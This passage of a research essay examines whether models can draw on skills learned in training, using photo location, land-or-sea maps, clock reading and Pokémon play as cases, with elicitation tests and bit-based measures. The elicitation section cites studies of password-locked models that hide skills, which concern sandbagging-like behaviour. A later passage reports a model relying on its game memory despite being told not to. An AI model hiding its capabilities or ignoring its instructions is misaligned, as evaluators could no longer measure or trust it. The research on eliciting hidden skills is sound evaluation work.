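| One per person, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five per person, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| One wording per person, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the facts from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, a classifier could hardly ever identify the employer right after the person's name, but could do so almost perfectly just before the employer appeared. The model had apparently connected the employer with everything earlier in the biography, such as the birth date and university, and not with the name alone. A question containing only the name therefore didn't give it enough information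 to answer. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six facts right after the name.

One could say that the first model never learned where anyone worked, only how to continue a text. On that view, premise 2 failed rather than premise 4, because training hadn't built the skill. Either way, predicting the training text well didn't enable the model to answer questions about it. Likewise, a model that has learned to predict "Whitby" from the words around a picture has no basis for predicting it when a user supplies only the picture.

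Allen-Zhu and Li found two ways to avoid the problem without rewording every biography. First, they mixed questions about half of the people into the original training. The model then answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even though each person had one fixed biography. Second, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed. The extra biographies had to be similar in form to the original ones, since adding ordinary encyclopedia and book text didn't have this effect.

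### Visual information missing from the answers

Vision-language models usually contain an image encoder, which converts a picture into numbers, and a language model, which produces the answer. A smaller component called a projector connects the two. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared what could be read from the encoder with the whole model's answers.

In one task, a first picture has one marked point, and a second picture shows the same scene in different light or from a different angle. The model has to choose which of four marked points in the second picture matches the first. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its numbers for the first point with its numbers for each of the four and chose the most similar. This method was right 81.9% of the time with an encoder called DINOv2. The complete model containing the same encoder was right 17.0%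 of the time, which is worse than guessing. It scored 25.1% with a blank image. CLIP, which unlike DINOv2 learned from captions, scored 53.2% as an encoder and 18.1% as part of a complete model.

The information remained in the projector and most layers of the language model, where the researchers could still use it to solve the tasks, though for some tasks it declined sharply in the last layer. They also added up to ten adjustable vectors to the prompt and tuned them on 1,000 examples. This helped only slightly, so the wording of the prompt wasn't the main problem. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples worked better, and on most tasks it helped most when they adjusted the language model rather than the encoder or projector. After this training, the language model's attention to the marked points increased.

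This shows that a model can contain useful information that its answers don't reflect. But it is weaker evidence against premise 4 than the large gap suggests. In the main experiments, the developers had trained only the projector that connects the two parts and had left the language model's weights unchanged, so the language model hadn't learned to match points between pictures as a subtask. The encoder also had some help, because the researchers' program found the marked points and selected what to compare. The complete model had to find the points, read their labels and understand the question. However, Fu and colleagues found similar gaps in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder to work with the language model.

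*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) improved the accuracy of several model families without any training, by highlighting the parts of the picture that the models' deeper layers had identified as evidence. At least some of the gap therefore comes from models failing to use evidence they have already identified, and changing the input can reduce it.

### Why photo location may be easier to call up

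These experiments mostly use narrow training data. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models failed when the training text stated each fact once, in a fixed position. People caption photographs of Lisbon in thousands of ways, putting the city's name at the beginning, at the end or in a hashtag, often with little other text from which a model could guess it. The picture is then the best clue to the city's name, much as the person's name was the best clue to the facts in the varied biographies. A village with only one captioned photograph is more like a person with one biography. Even so, the celebrity experiment suggests that training on well-documented places could help a model use what it knows about the village.

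Many captions also name the place where the photo was taken, so training rewards the language model for using the visual information about location. Hardly anyone writes down which points match in two pictures. The experiments therefore cast much more doubt on premise 4 as a general rule than as a claim about photo location.

Another reply is that worked examples often make a skill usable. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) compared pretrained models with 90 versions fine-tuned on instructions for many tasks. The models had 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, the pretrained models scored close to random guessing. With examples, their performance correlated significantly with that of the instruction-tuned versions, which were given no examples. Instruction tuning seems largely to let a model do from a plain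 request what it could previously do from examples, though it helped more with the kinds of task it covered.

This makes it more plausible that a chat model such as o3 can report a location on request because of post-training on other questions. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured only a correlation, and they tested models that are now old on text tasks, not photographs.

Worked examples didn't help much in the one visual case that Fu and colleagues tried. On a task that asks which of several pictures shows a different object, a single example raised Qwen-VL's accuracy from 43.0% to 45.2%, with an uncertainty of about two points on each figure. Longer training doesn't always work either, as the missing women in hats show. The effectiveness of these remedies has to be tested separately for each skill.

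### Testing how accessible a skill is

A researcher who wants to know whether a model has a skill can try progressively stronger ways of eliciting it:

| Test | What success suggests | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | The skill is directly accessible. | The model may have misunderstood or refused the request. |
| Several wordings | The model has the skill, but depends on how the user asks. | It may need to see what kind of answer the user wants. |
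| Worked examples | The model had the skill, or learned a simple task from the examples. | It may have the information in a form that prompts don't reach. |
| Brief fine-tuning | The model had most of the skill, or learned it during the fine-tuning. | The skill is probably missing, but the training may have been poor. |

*The Elicitation Game* gives some support for this order. The researchers hid skills in language models behind a password, then tried to bring them out without the password. According to their summary, fine-tuning worked best, while worked examples and writing the first few words of the model's answer for it were both reasonably effective. Altering the models' internal activity was not effective, although it had been the more reliable method for Park and colleagues' image generators. A cautious tester would therefore treat altering internal activity as an extra check, not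 as the final test.

The first test needs unpublished photographs, so that the model can't simply recognise them. It also has to distinguish wrong answers from missing ones, because many of the zeros in GeoGuesser Bench came from models that never gave an answer.

For the second test, the researcher should write the wordings in advance and confirm the best one on new photographs. If a model is right half the time with each of 20 wordings, and each wording is tried on a separate set of 100 photographs, the best will score about 59% on average by chance. Trying several wordings is still worthwhile, since changing the name of a language greatly improved PaLM's results. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work in which models answered paraphrased questions inconsistently and trained probes recovered more knowledge than ordinary prompts did.

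Varying the image can also help. *SemVink* (2025) tested vision-language models on images with hidden content, such as a shape visible only when one looks at the whole scene. The models missed the content in full-size images but could recognise it in shrunken ones. The proposed explanation is that the amount of repeated detail in a large image obscures its overall structure. A tester who varied only the wording might have concluded that the models couldn't recognise such shapes at all.

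In the third test, the examples should come from different regions than the test photographs. Otherwise they may give clues, such as a type of road sign, as well as showing the model what to do. The researcher could also run the test with the places in the examples swapped, so that the photographs are paired with the wrong places. If accuracy improves just as much, the examples helped mainly by showing what an answer should look like.

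Failing all four tests would be fairly good evidence that a model can't locate photographs, but it wouldn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed to answer questions after fine-tuning, although they could recite the biographies that contained the answers.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

The last test has the weakness noted earlier, that fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal one. In recent studies, researchers try to tell which happened by measuring how much the model had to learn.

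*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes a measure in bits. Before the model trains on each example, the researcher records its loss on the correct answer. The excess description length is then

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th example just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum in brackets is the number of bits needed to send all the answers to someone who has the same model and trains it on each answer as it arrives. The last term is what it would cost to send the same number of new answers using the finished model. The difference estimates how much useful information the model has absorbed.

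Suppose two models each train on 1,000 photographs labelled with countries, and both go from a loss of 7 bits per photograph to 1 bit. The first model stays at 7 bits for ten photographs and then drops to 1, so its excess, the total loss above its final level, is 10 × 6 = 60 bits. The second model improves steadily over the whole set. Its loss averages 3 bits above its final level, so its excess is about 3,000 bits. The two models have the same loss before and after training, but the first probably already knew what most of the countries look like, because 60 bits is far too little information to describe them.

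*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models. It reports that when training elicits an existing capability, a few bits in a single example are often enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits training differently, by changing only a few of the model's weights. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap that remained after pretraining. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, or 8 bits for each of 200 countries. If such a small change made a model good at naming countries from photographs, the model must have already learned nearly everything it needed.

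But a low excess can be misleading. A model that learns nothing also has an excess of about zero, because its loss never falls, so researchers need to check that its accuracy improved. The excess can also be low because the model learned a simple new rule from very few examples. And the first fall in loss may only reflect the model learning the format of the answers, since even a model that can't locate photographs will soon learn to reply with the name of a country instead of a description of the scene. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* treats learning the format as a separate early effect. A researcher could measure this effect by first training the model to name countries in response to a different kind of question.

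The same accounting applies to worked examples in a prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures the value of a prompt's contents by the number of bits they save, so prompting and fine-tuning can be compared on one scale. It also cites a 2025 study in which models given information in a prompt generalised more flexibly, for several kinds of inference, than models fine-tuned on the same information. So a model that succeeds with worked examples may do less well after fine-tuning on them, and the third test isn't just a weaker version of the fourth.

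For photographs, the most convincing test might be to fine-tune a model on one part of the world and test it on another. If a few hundred European photographs made a model much better at locating pictures from South America, it couldn't have learned from them what South America looks like. The test pictures should contain no writing, so that the model can't use Spanish or Portuguese signs to link the two continents. Allen-Zhu and Li used the same idea by asking about people whom the fine-tuning questions had left out.

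Experiments on hidden skills suggest that such an improvement is possible. Greenblatt and Roger found that fine-tuning a password-locked model on one skill could also bring back others, including some hidden behind different passwords. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations to train on, for example when the model is better at the task than anyone who could provide them. This is less of a problem for photo location, because any photograph with known coordinates comes with a correct answer, though not the reasoning behind it.

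## Other skills that test the account

Mis-Understandings proposed the subtask account to explain photo location, so success at photo location can't show that the account holds more generally. The account should also predict which other skills a plain prompt can call up. On this account, models should do well at recognising authors and at telling land from sea by coordinates, because knowing the answer often helps predict the words that follow. They should do badly at reading clocks, because captions seldom depend on the time shown. Reading game screens was the other half of Bartosik's puzzle, so it isn't a new test, but the results have changed a lot since 2025.

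### Recognising authors

In Bartosik's thread, brambleboy compared locating photos with stylometry (identifying writers by their style). brambleboy wrote that language models are very good at stylometry because they have had so much practice inferring things about authors from patterns in text.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose, to invent a number, that knowing a blogger's habits saves a model 0.02 bits per word. Over a 500-word post that comes to 10 bits, nearly twice what the model in the earlier example saved by narrowing down a place name. Every text has an author, and scholars who argue over who wrote a disputed text explain their methods at length. The account therefore predicts that a model can be prompted to identify authors.

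But a model can get most of this benefit without knowing who the author is. If the first paragraph has short sentences and few commas, the model can predict more of the same. Web pages also usually put the author's name above the text, so training rewards the model for predicting the prose from the name. The model is trained to name the author only when the name comes last, as in a signed letter or a quotation followed by its source. This order could matter, because models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments tied each fact to the text that came before it. Models should be best at naming authors whom people often quote.

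People seldom write down what they infer about a writer's traits, such as age or occupation. But some writers mention that they are nurses or that they grew up in Leeds, so models should be better at inferring traits that writers often disclose than those they seldom disclose.

brambleboy gave no accuracy figure and cited no test, so the remark can't count as a success for the account. A convincing figure would have to come from prose the model couldn't have seen, because a model that remembers a famous passage probably also remembers who wrote it. The writers would also need to cover the same subjects. Otherwise the model might recognise a blogger by an interest in steam engines.

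### Land or sea

In *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?* (2025), the LessWrong user henry tested what language models have learned about the shape of the continents. The test used a grid over the globe, usually with a point every two degrees, or about 16,000 in total. Each point had a separate prompt, which contained its latitude and longitude and an instruction to answer only "Land" or "Water".

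If the developer's interface revealed the model's probabilities, henry calculated

P(land) = p("Land") / (p("Land") + p("Water")).

For example, if the model gave "Land" a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, the point came out as 75% land. For other models, henry usually asked the question four times and counted the answers.

The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, with half a billion parameters, labelled everything as land. A model three times as large had learned little more than that the north-east of the map contains more land than the south-west. The 7-billion-parameter model produced separate blobs for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania, and larger models added recognisable versions of Africa and South America. The largest Llama 3.1 model and GPT-4.1 both produced sharp maps, and GPT-4.1 did so well that henry suspected OpenAI had trained it on artificial geographical data.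 Size was not the only factor. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than an older Llama with 70 billion, and a Qwen model that Alibaba had trained further on programming did worse than the ordinary version.

henry deliberately didn't score the maps, so these are judgements by eye. They can differ: henry complained of not getting a clear picture from the Gemini series, while Willison picked out Gemini 2.5 Flash's map as one of the better ones.

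Judging whether a pair of coordinates is on land fits the subtask account well. Encyclopedia articles often give coordinates, and a model that knows what lies there can better predict the surrounding text. But people rarely write down whether a pair of coordinates is on land, and it is hard to imagine a guide to working it out from memory. If models learned the skill because it helped them predict other text, then a plain prompt elicited a skill whose result the training text seldom states.

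A commenter, Leo, objected that the training text probably includes huge public tables of coordinates, such as the GeoNames database, and that the maps may only show what models retained from these tables. When another commenter asked whether the maps came just from geographic data in the training text, henry answered that the text was very unlikely to contain the exact question. henry added that smaller models drew smooth, elliptical continents, whereas a model that had memorised individual places should have drawn spikes of land around population centres.

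The smooth continents are good evidence against the idea that models look up each point. Towns are scarce in both the Sahara and the Atlantic, so a model that only compared points with a list of towns might mark the desert as sea. But a model could also learn smooth continents from tables of places and their coordinates. These tables don't count against the account, because a row that pairs Timbuktu with its coordinates is exactly the kind of exposure the account requires. They do make the result less surprising, because they come much closer to stating the answer than ordinary prose does.

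Other results suggest that the models generalise between nearby points. One commenter asked GPT-5 about an address in what3words, a system that labels each small square of the Earth with three words. Even with web search, GPT-5 concluded that the address was probably at sea, though it was in Westminster. This was a single trial, but it is consistent with the models relying on nearby points, because neighbouring squares have unrelated labels and knowing one doesn't help with the next. Truong (2026) likewise argues that questions about coordinates, such as which city lies at 48.86°N and 2.35°E, require spatial reasoning as well as recall.

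The maps also contain errors unrelated to geography. One Qwen map has a large cross along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number. Another commenter noticed that many models separated New Zealand from other land but joined Madagascar to Africa. This might be because English-language text covers New Zealand much more thoroughly, but Madagascar is also far closer to a continent, so a slightly blurred map would join it to Africa.

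*There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) found similar knowledge inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training a simple predictor to recover landmarks' positions from the model's internal activity. The predictor missed by 535 miles on average, after jacob_drori had removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks because the model didn't know which countries they were in. Commenters pointed out that much simpler systems give similar results, since texts tend to mention neighbouring places together. henry's experiment is better evidence for direct access because the models answered the question themselves.

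### Clocks

Training data for photo location includes both guides that explain the method and captions that name the place. For clocks, step-by-step lessons on telling the time are common, but few captions state the time shown. Models should therefore read clocks well if guides are enough, and badly if exposure in captions matters more.

ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* tests whether a model can tell if a clock shows a valid time and, if so, read it. The model then has to add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle, or convert the time to another time zone. When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best model scored 13.3% and people scored 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. When a model read the clock correctly, it almost always got the other questions right too, so the difficulty was in reading the dial. Alek Safar, who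 created the benchmark, suggested that training data contain few unusual clock designs and that models have trouble turning a clock face into text.

Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help, since knowing the procedure is of little use to a model that can't tell where the clock's hands point. On a later leaderboard, the ordinary version of Alibaba's largest Qwen3-VL model scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons first scored 14.4%. GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. These versions also differ in their post-training, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause of the lower scores.

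These results fit the account, and they count against the idea that a written guide is enough by itself. They don't show that rare captions are the cause, because the task may just be hard. IPTC (2026), a research centre in Madrid, describes three steps: finding the hands, judging which way they point and converting that into a time. A model that is slightly unreliable at each step will often get the final answer wrong.

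The newest scores are harder for the account to explain. Citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 reached 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people. Captions on the web probably had not begun to mention the time much more often. Developers may have trained their models on clocks, which would be easy because a program can draw any number of clocks and check the answers. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reported on a study that used artificial clocks and quoted one of its researchers on the need for extensive training and testing with varied inputs.

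General ability alone doesn't seem to explain the score, because Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model of about the same age, came last. OpenAI's o3 scored 12.2% on clocks at high reasoning effort, about a quarter of GPT-5.4's score, but in Goedecke's test GPT-5.4's median error in locating photographs was almost twice o3's. Neither general ability nor a fixed stock of captions explains both the improvement on clocks and the decline on photographs, so the developers' choices about later training probably matter a good deal.

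### What a game screen requires

The many online walkthroughs of Pokémon Red cover where to go and whom to talk to, but rarely how to recognise a door, since players can see one. The account therefore predicts that a model will know the story but misread the screen, which is roughly what happened in 2025.

However, poor vision was only one of the problems in *Research Notes*. When Claude 3.7 stood in tall grass and had to draw a map of its surroundings in text characters, it drew an almost solid forest. All three models needed a coloured overlay that marked obstacles in red and open ground in cyan, and they still sometimes tried to walk through the red squares. But when the hobbyist replaced the screenshot with a map of obstacles taken from the game's memory, the models still couldn't produce a usable map of the area, so better vision alone wouldn't have fixed their mapping.

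Mistaken beliefs made things worse. o3 once noted a slightly wrong position for some Poké Balls, then used hundreds of actions trying to pick them up there because it relied on its notes instead of the screen.

*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck in Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game where the player pushes boulders onto switches. The post says that they couldn't see the switches, whereas Opus 4.7 could, and finished the game in May 2026. One viewer disagreed, recalling that Opus 4.6 had noticed the switches but dismissed them as decoration. If so, part of what looked like poor vision was a failure to work out what the switches were for.

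The harness, the software that connects the model to the game, had also changed. Opus 4.7 could enlarge parts of the screen, save screenshots and queue more button presses at once, although it saw the switches without enlarging them. The developer had removed other aids, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play. So the step counts for different models aren't comparable.

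In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a 2004 remake with more detailed graphics, using only raw screenshots. The announcement didn't give the number of steps or attempts. For *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Qingze Hu (2026) built a simple harness that gave Fable 5 only the screen and its own notes. The model won the first of eight badges in 1,785 turns, and the run cost $65.40. Hu made only one run and didn't continue to the end of the game, but this is good evidence that the model could play from the screen.

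Hu then read the logs and found that Fable 5 had written down, 141 turns before the game mentioned it, that it needed to fetch "Oak's Parcel". Hu was using a Chinese translation of the game, yet the model's notes were full of English place names. It also recalled which creatures its opponents would have. The prompt had told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games.

To see how much this memory was worth, Hu gave the same model a fan-made game with a new story, released in 2026, for which it was unlikely to have seen a guide. *The Brave Wanderer* compares the two runs after 2,000 turns each:

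| Measure | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, as human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Output per turn, in tokens | 257 | 461 |
| Total cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

Fable 5 once stood in front of a building that it correctly described as looking like a Pokémon Center, then walked past it. More than a thousand turns later, when a task required it to go there, it couldn't find its way back. It had recognised the building but hadn't learned where it was. This example supports Hu's conclusion that the bottleneck is turning pixels into a map of the surroundings. The comparison as a whole supports it less clearly, because the new game also begins in a harder maze.

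Finishing a game may not require vision. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes a system that completed the game in September 2026 without reading the screen. It chose from written lists of options, which Claude Opus 5 adjusted whenever the system got stuck.

Newer models may also be better at unfamiliar games than Fable 5 was. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments new to the model. The model wrote out the rules of each environment in its own shorthand. These results show skill at working out how a game behaves, but they don't isolate how well the model reads pixel art.

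### Few screenshots or poor perception of shape

Labelled game screenshots are scarce, as brambleboy pointed out, but this is hardly a competing explanation to the subtask account, since it just means that exposure was low. Mo Putera, another participant, quoted the writer Gwern, who observed that good pixel art generators rely on models trained on ordinary images. If what a model learns from photographs also helps it read pixel art, the shortage of labelled screenshots may matter less.

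A rival explanation from the thread is that photographs contain lots of fine detail, while a pixel-art staircase makes sense only as a whole. AI vision, brambleboy noted, relies more on texture and less on shape than human vision does. On this view, models could fail at Pokémon even if the web had millions of labelled screenshots.

Nate Showell suggested trying later games in the series, which have more detailed graphics, and Hu's runs partly do this. Fable 5 did well on FireRed, and Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports even faster progress on Sapphire, which has similar graphics. On the older Pokémon Crystal, the model failed three times to get past one of the first roads. Hu blames its poorer memory of Crystal's map, but Crystal also has coarser graphics, so either could be the cause. Neither explains the lost Pokémon Center very well, because the model had identified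 the building.

Reading clocks doesn't distinguish the subtask account from the texture explanation either. Both predict that models will fail, because the angle of a clock's hands is a matter of shape and captions rarely mention it. A useful test would need skills for which the two predictions differ. Captions in car advertisements name the car, which a person can often recognise from its outline. Captions hardly ever say which of two carpets is more worn, although the texture shows it. The subtask account therefore predicts that models will be better at identifying cars than at comparing carpets, and the texture explanation predicts the opposite.

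### Explaining the results afterwards

The main objection is that nobody estimated how useful these skills were before seeing the results. Mis-Understandings already knew that o3 was good at GeoGuessr and bad at Pokémon. Anyone who knows that models struggle to read clocks will look for and find reasons why that skill would seldom help.

These results don't support the account, because it could explain the opposite results just as easily. If models read clocks perfectly, one could say that clocks appear in many photographs, that the time of day affects what people in them are doing, and that primary schools publish guides to reading clocks. If models couldn't tell land from sea, one could say that nobody writes "water" after a pair of coordinates.

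Four skills are also very few. Someone who knew only that models succeed at two of them and fail at the other two would have a one in six chance of guessing which two succeed, because there are six ways to choose two skills from four.

Some people in these discussions did guard against hindsight. A commenter on henry's post repeated the experiment with the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical shape, by asking GPT-4o whether individual points belong to it. The commenter hid the resulting picture so that readers could first predict how good it would be. Under the account, the picture should be poor, since many texts explain the formula but few list which points are in the set. The picture was rough, but testing a point can take many rounds of calculation and GPT-4o had to answer at once, so the difficulty of the task explains the result equally well. People following Claude's progress through Pokémon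 Red also recorded forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. According to commenters, the 2025 forecasts were too optimistic about Claude's speed, but the 2026 ones were much better.

### A test with predictions made in advance

A fair test would start with a list of perhaps 40 skills that nobody has yet tried on the models. One group of researchers would estimate each skill's exposure from public training data. They could use the method suggested earlier for coordinates. They would give a small model the answer, such as the make of car in the picture, and measure how many bits this saves on average. They would also record how often the text states the answer, how many guides exist and how well people do the task.

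The researchers would use these estimates to publish, for each skill, the probability that a plain prompt gets the model above a stated accuracy. Supporters of the rival explanations would publish their own probabilities. A second group, which hadn't chosen the skills, would then test several models on new material and count refusals separately from wrong answers. At least one model should have been trained only on the public data, apart from general instruction training, so that its successes couldn't come from training exercises the researchers didn't know about.

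The Brier score is a simple way to compare the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − r)²,

where p is the forecast probability of success and r is 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the model succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, and lower is better. To be worth keeping, the subtask account would have to beat that score and also beat forecasts based only on how difficult people find each task.

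The most informative skills to test would be those that often help prediction but whose results people seldom write down, such as estimating a writer's age. If models did well only when training text often states the answer, the account's claim would not hold for subtasks in general. It would amount to little more than the claim that models can do tasks that their training data show people doing.

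None of the four skills has been tested this way, so the last column of this table lists other possible explanations for each result.

| Skill | Does it often help prediction? | Do guides exist? | Prediction | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising authors | Yes, slightly but in almost every text | Yes | Success | Reportedly very good, but brambleboy gives no accuracy | Memorised passages or favourite subjects |
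| Telling land from sea by coordinates | Fairly often, where texts give coordinates | Probably not | Success | Recognisable maps from many larger models, sharp ones from the best | Coordinate tables that nearly state the answer |
| Reading clocks | Rarely | Yes, very many | Failure | Best score 13.3% in 2025 and 50.6% by April 2026 | Difficulty at first, then possibly training on clocks |
| Reading game screens | Rarely | Yes for the story, seldom for the graphics | Failure | Poor in 2025; by mid-2026 Fable 5 could play FireRed from screenshots | Weak perception of shape, poor navigation, memorised walkthroughs |
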